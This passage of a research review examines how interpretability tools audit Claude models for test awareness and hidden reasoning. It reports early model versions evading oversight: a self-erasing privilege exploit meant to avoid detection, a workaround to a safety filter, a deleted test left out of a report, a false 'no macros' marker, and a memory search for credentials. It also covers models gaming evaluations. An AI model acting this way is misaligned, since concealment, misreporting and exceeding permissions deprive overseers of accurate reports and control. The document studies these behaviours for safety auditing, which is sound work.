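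Suppressing a feature shows what effect it can have, but not how much it matters in ordinary runs. Anthropic took 1,000 unsteered honeypot responses from an earlier snapshot and used the four original features to predict which were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, and they explain little of the variation in behaviour between responses.

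Outside researchers were less reassured by the model's good scores than Anthropic was. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained its low rates of deception. Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt argue that the model's gaming of evaluations seriously undermines them as evidence of alignment. Anthropic's main counter-evidence is that even the strongest suppression left the honeypot rate below that of Sonnet 4, at about 11 per cent. But suppression may leave some awareness, which could still improve behaviour. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research raises the possibility that removing the visible signs of awareness leaves the latent ones.

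Researchers can use a model organism to check whether such steering works, because they know how the model behaves outside tests. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to behave differently in tests, for example by adding type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to its code. A steering direction taken from the model before this training made the trained model act as if it were deployed. Steering can therefore reveal behaviour that would not otherwise appear in a test, at least when researchers have trained in the difference.

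The effect of suppression also varies between models. Anthropic left honeypot-like prompts out of the training of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Suppressing awareness in that model again reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misaligned behaviour.

### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used verbal explanations to measure Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. If a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 explanations, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Another grader looked for suspicion in the model's own words. Two researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97 per cent agreement with the first grader.

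The researchers applied both measures to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The explanations indicated awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

The researchers set the threshold at 5 per cent because 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had also counted as aware. For a sample that small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 13 per cent, so an evaluation just above the threshold may not differ from ordinary use. False alarms are also likely because one explanation is enough to count a transcript as aware. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.08 per cent per explanation would flag 4 per cent of transcripts.

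On the blackmail test, the explanations indicated awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, partly because the measure sampled only 50 random tokens per response. If a statement of suspicion takes up 1 per cent of a response, a sample of that size will miss it about 60 per cent of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). But explanations of tokens right next to such statements did not mention the suspicion either.

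The explanations omitted the model's suspicion that it was being tested, which was already in its output. A linear probe on the same tokens would help show whether the activations there still encoded that suspicion. Either way, an auditor who relied on those explanations would have wrongly concluded that the model did not suspect a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, and do not treat it as calibrated. A score of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model believed it was being tested 20 per cent of the time, and sampling a different number of tokens would give a different score.

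### The measurement in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, takes its explanations from the colon just before each of the model's replies, rather than sampling at random. The model often stores information there about what it is going to write. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and plays the user. Anthropic first removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring.

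Of the remaining turns, 83.0 per cent showed no awareness in either the output or the explanations, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous, and 7.6 per cent showed awareness, most of it absent from the output. In a control set of about 2,700 turns from ordinary Claude Code sessions, only seven showed awareness in the explanations and none in the output. The rate is much lower in the control set, but that set consists of coding work, and Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false alarms.

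Anthropic also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the judgements based on explanations. If both are meant to measure the same awareness, at least one measures it poorly. Anthropic is more confident in transcripts that both methods flagged. In one, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. Its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation but not a test, while an explanation described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

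To find out whether such awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed directions for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed in an early version of the model. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model became more willing to help with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Control directions built from unrelated sentences, such as sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station, had smaller or non-significant effects.

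### Recognising a test or recognising its format

No one can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief. They steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the explanation-based measure and steering away lowered it. This held even for general-knowledge and science benchmarks on which the model never voiced suspicion.

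In another check, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four substances it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that none of this shows a belief. An activation that represented only how artificial a prompt looked, or its benchmark format, would change in the same way as one that represented a belief when researchers compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model or edited the prompts. The verbaliser might describe that activation as an evaluation even if the model had drawn no conclusion about its own situation.

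The realism edits are particularly open to this objection, because they remove the lettered options and formal wording along with reasons to suspect a test. Steering is a somewhat better check, since the steering direction comes from an explicit announcement of a test. But adding this direction could make testing prominent as a topic without making the model treat the current conversation as a test. The control data illustrate this difference, since both of the Claude Code transcripts that counted as aware were real conversations about designing evaluations.

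Researchers could separate the effect of format from that of recognising an invented scenario by varying the two independently. They could compare exam questions that real users had pasted into a chat with informal test messages in which one detail, such as an obviously fictional email address, revealed that the scenario was invented. The exam questions should score higher if the measure follows format, and the informal tests should score higher if it follows recognition. Even the second result would not show how the model used that recognition.

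The distinction matters when a developer explains a model's behaviour by what the model believed. In a 2026 report on incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because a mistake had given them internet access, and that they had mostly believed the targets were simulated. Tim Hua, who works on behavioural evaluations at Transluce, replied that there is not yet a reliable science for determining what a model believes at a given moment. Hua asked whether Anthropic had checked the activations with NLAs or activation oracles, or had steered the models towards treating the environment as real. Written reasoning alone would be weak evidence of what the models believed.

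### Stated reasons and internal signals

Anthropic used SAE features to search the training transcripts of Mythos Preview. It flagged a transcript when a feature for a concern such as deception reached the top 1 per cent of its values in a reference set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the results and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the subject or writing fiction. Researchers then reviewed the most concerning groups. In one flagged transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that specified how its task would be graded.

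Anthropic used both features and verbal explanations to examine some other transcripts. These came from early versions of the model, and Anthropic has not seen the final version engage in the cover-ups described in the first two rows of the table.

| Episode | Model's output | Features | Verbal explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unauthorised exploit erases itself | A comment says this keeps later file comparisons clean | Strategic manipulation; concealed or deceptive actions | "cleanup to avoid detection" |
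| The model finds an answer it was told not to look up | Calls the access unintentional and widens its margin of error to avoid suspicion | Nothing concerning during the search; cheating and avoiding suspicion afterwards | Cheating "while maintaining plausible deniability" |
| A safety filter blocks a dangerous setting | Accepts the block, then leaves a place for the user to add the setting | Evasion, secrecy and policy violation | The workaround is legitimate (at the moment of the block) |
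| The model deletes a test that its own change broke | Calls the test file redundant and omits the deletion from its report | Self-aware rule-breaking, but nothing about grading | Worry that a grader will penalise the deletion |

In the first episode, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it inserted code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. It then made the code remove itself, and its stated reason was to keep file comparisons clean. That reason is technically plausible, but the features and the verbal explanations both indicated concealment. These two sources of evidence are not fully independent, because both rely on the same model's activations. The model had also called its own plan "sneaky" in its output, so a person who read the whole transcript might have reached the same conclusion.

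The second episode partly supports the model's account. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests the access was accidental. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared. As the model explained that it had not meant to see the answer, a feature for rationalising theft was active, and Anthropic infers that the model regarded its explanation as somewhat disingenuous. That inference is less secure, because the feature might respond to any text that makes an excuse. The model wrote out its plan to look less suspicious in its reasoning, so identifying that plan requires no such inference.

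The blocked setting comes closest to showing that features can reveal something the explanations miss. Secrecy features were active as the model wrote its workaround, although the text did not mention concealment. The explanations described deferring the setting to the user as "the right call", but they came from earlier, when the filter blocked the model. Anthropic sees no conflict, because a model can represent that it is getting around a check without representing this as wrong. Researchers would need explanations from the tokens on which the secrecy features were active to show that the explanations left something out.

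For the deleted test, explanations for about a tenth of the tokens mentioned a grader, but Anthropic found no active feature for awareness of grading. It trusts the explanations because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. A missing feature is plausible, since the SAE in the Haiku 3.5 auditing experiment also lacked the relevant concept. However, the system prompt stated that most of the reward would come from making the failing tests pass. The verbaliser could have picked up that statement from the activations and added the worry about grading on its own.

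Another transcript also showed unspoken reasoning about grading. The task prohibited macros, small programs that automate steps in other software, but the model used one and added an unused variable stating that it had not. Explanations described the variable as a signal to possible checkers, though the model's text never mentioned grading. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader caused the behaviour in either transcript. OpenAI calls reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside a scenario "metagaming", and recommends studying it throughout training because it may not remain legible in a model's written reasoning.

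A feature that is active during misconduct does not necessarily promote it. In another Mythos Preview transcript, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched a running program's memory for them while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, but amplifying it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative view of it. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misconduct and stronger amplification reduced it, so tests at a single strength could have led to opposite conclusions about the feature's role.

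### Explanations that other evidence confirmed

A simpler case from the Opus 4.6 audit shows how features can support an explanation of a misleading answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. In the system prompt, they told the model that users could not see the tool's output and that it must report results accurately. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

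The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and used that answer instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, and it influenced the final answer more than a feature for the tool's number, which ended in 92.

The explanations also referred to deception and to an incorrect answer, which the graph did not test. These references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy at that point but had not planned to deceive. The evidence that it had no such plan is weaker, because explanations of earlier tokens could have omitted one, just as explanations in the blackmail test omitted a stated suspicion.

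In another case, the confirmation came from training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where the model replied in Russian, the explanations repeatedly referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the explanations mentioned that language far more often than other foreign languages.

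From this pattern, the researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and they later found such examples. The output showed only the change of language, but the explanations pointed to a cause that the researchers could check without relying on the verbaliser.

### Emotion probes and the literal text

Anthropic is uncertain whether its models have experiences that matter morally. The Mythos Preview assessment tests for negative emotion that the model represents but does not express. Anthropic built linear probes from stories in which characters feel particular emotions, and collected the model's responses to 450 questions about its circumstances, such as "How do you feel about this conversation ending?" A judge model rated the emotion in each response, and the probes measured the corresponding emotion concepts in the model's activations.

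The two measures correlated at 0.46 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), 0.45 for depression and 0.18 for calm, the lowest of the seven correlations. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, here about 3 to 21 per cent. Emotion that the model does not express could account for some of the remaining variance, but measurement noise would also lower the correlations. If half the variance in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.45.

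In some responses, the probes detected more negative emotion than the judge did, mostly where the model described an emotion without expressing it. Asked about metaphysical uncertainty, the model wrote of "something that functions like resistance" but added that it was "not distress exactly". The judge rated the expressed emotion at 1.2 out of 10, although activations for depression concepts were two standard deviations above their mean. The probes respond to emotion concepts whether they apply to the assistant, the user or a fictional character, so a high reading does not show that the model is hiding a feeling of its own.

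Features with labels such as "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" were also active in some responses with high probe readings for negative emotion. They were active around phrases such as "performing contentment", where the model was explicitly discussing the performance of emotions. Anthropic concludes that the features do not obviously indicate anything beyond the literal text, although their labels suggest concealment. A more informative test would check whether the same features still accompany high probe readings in responses that never mention feelings, performance or hiding.
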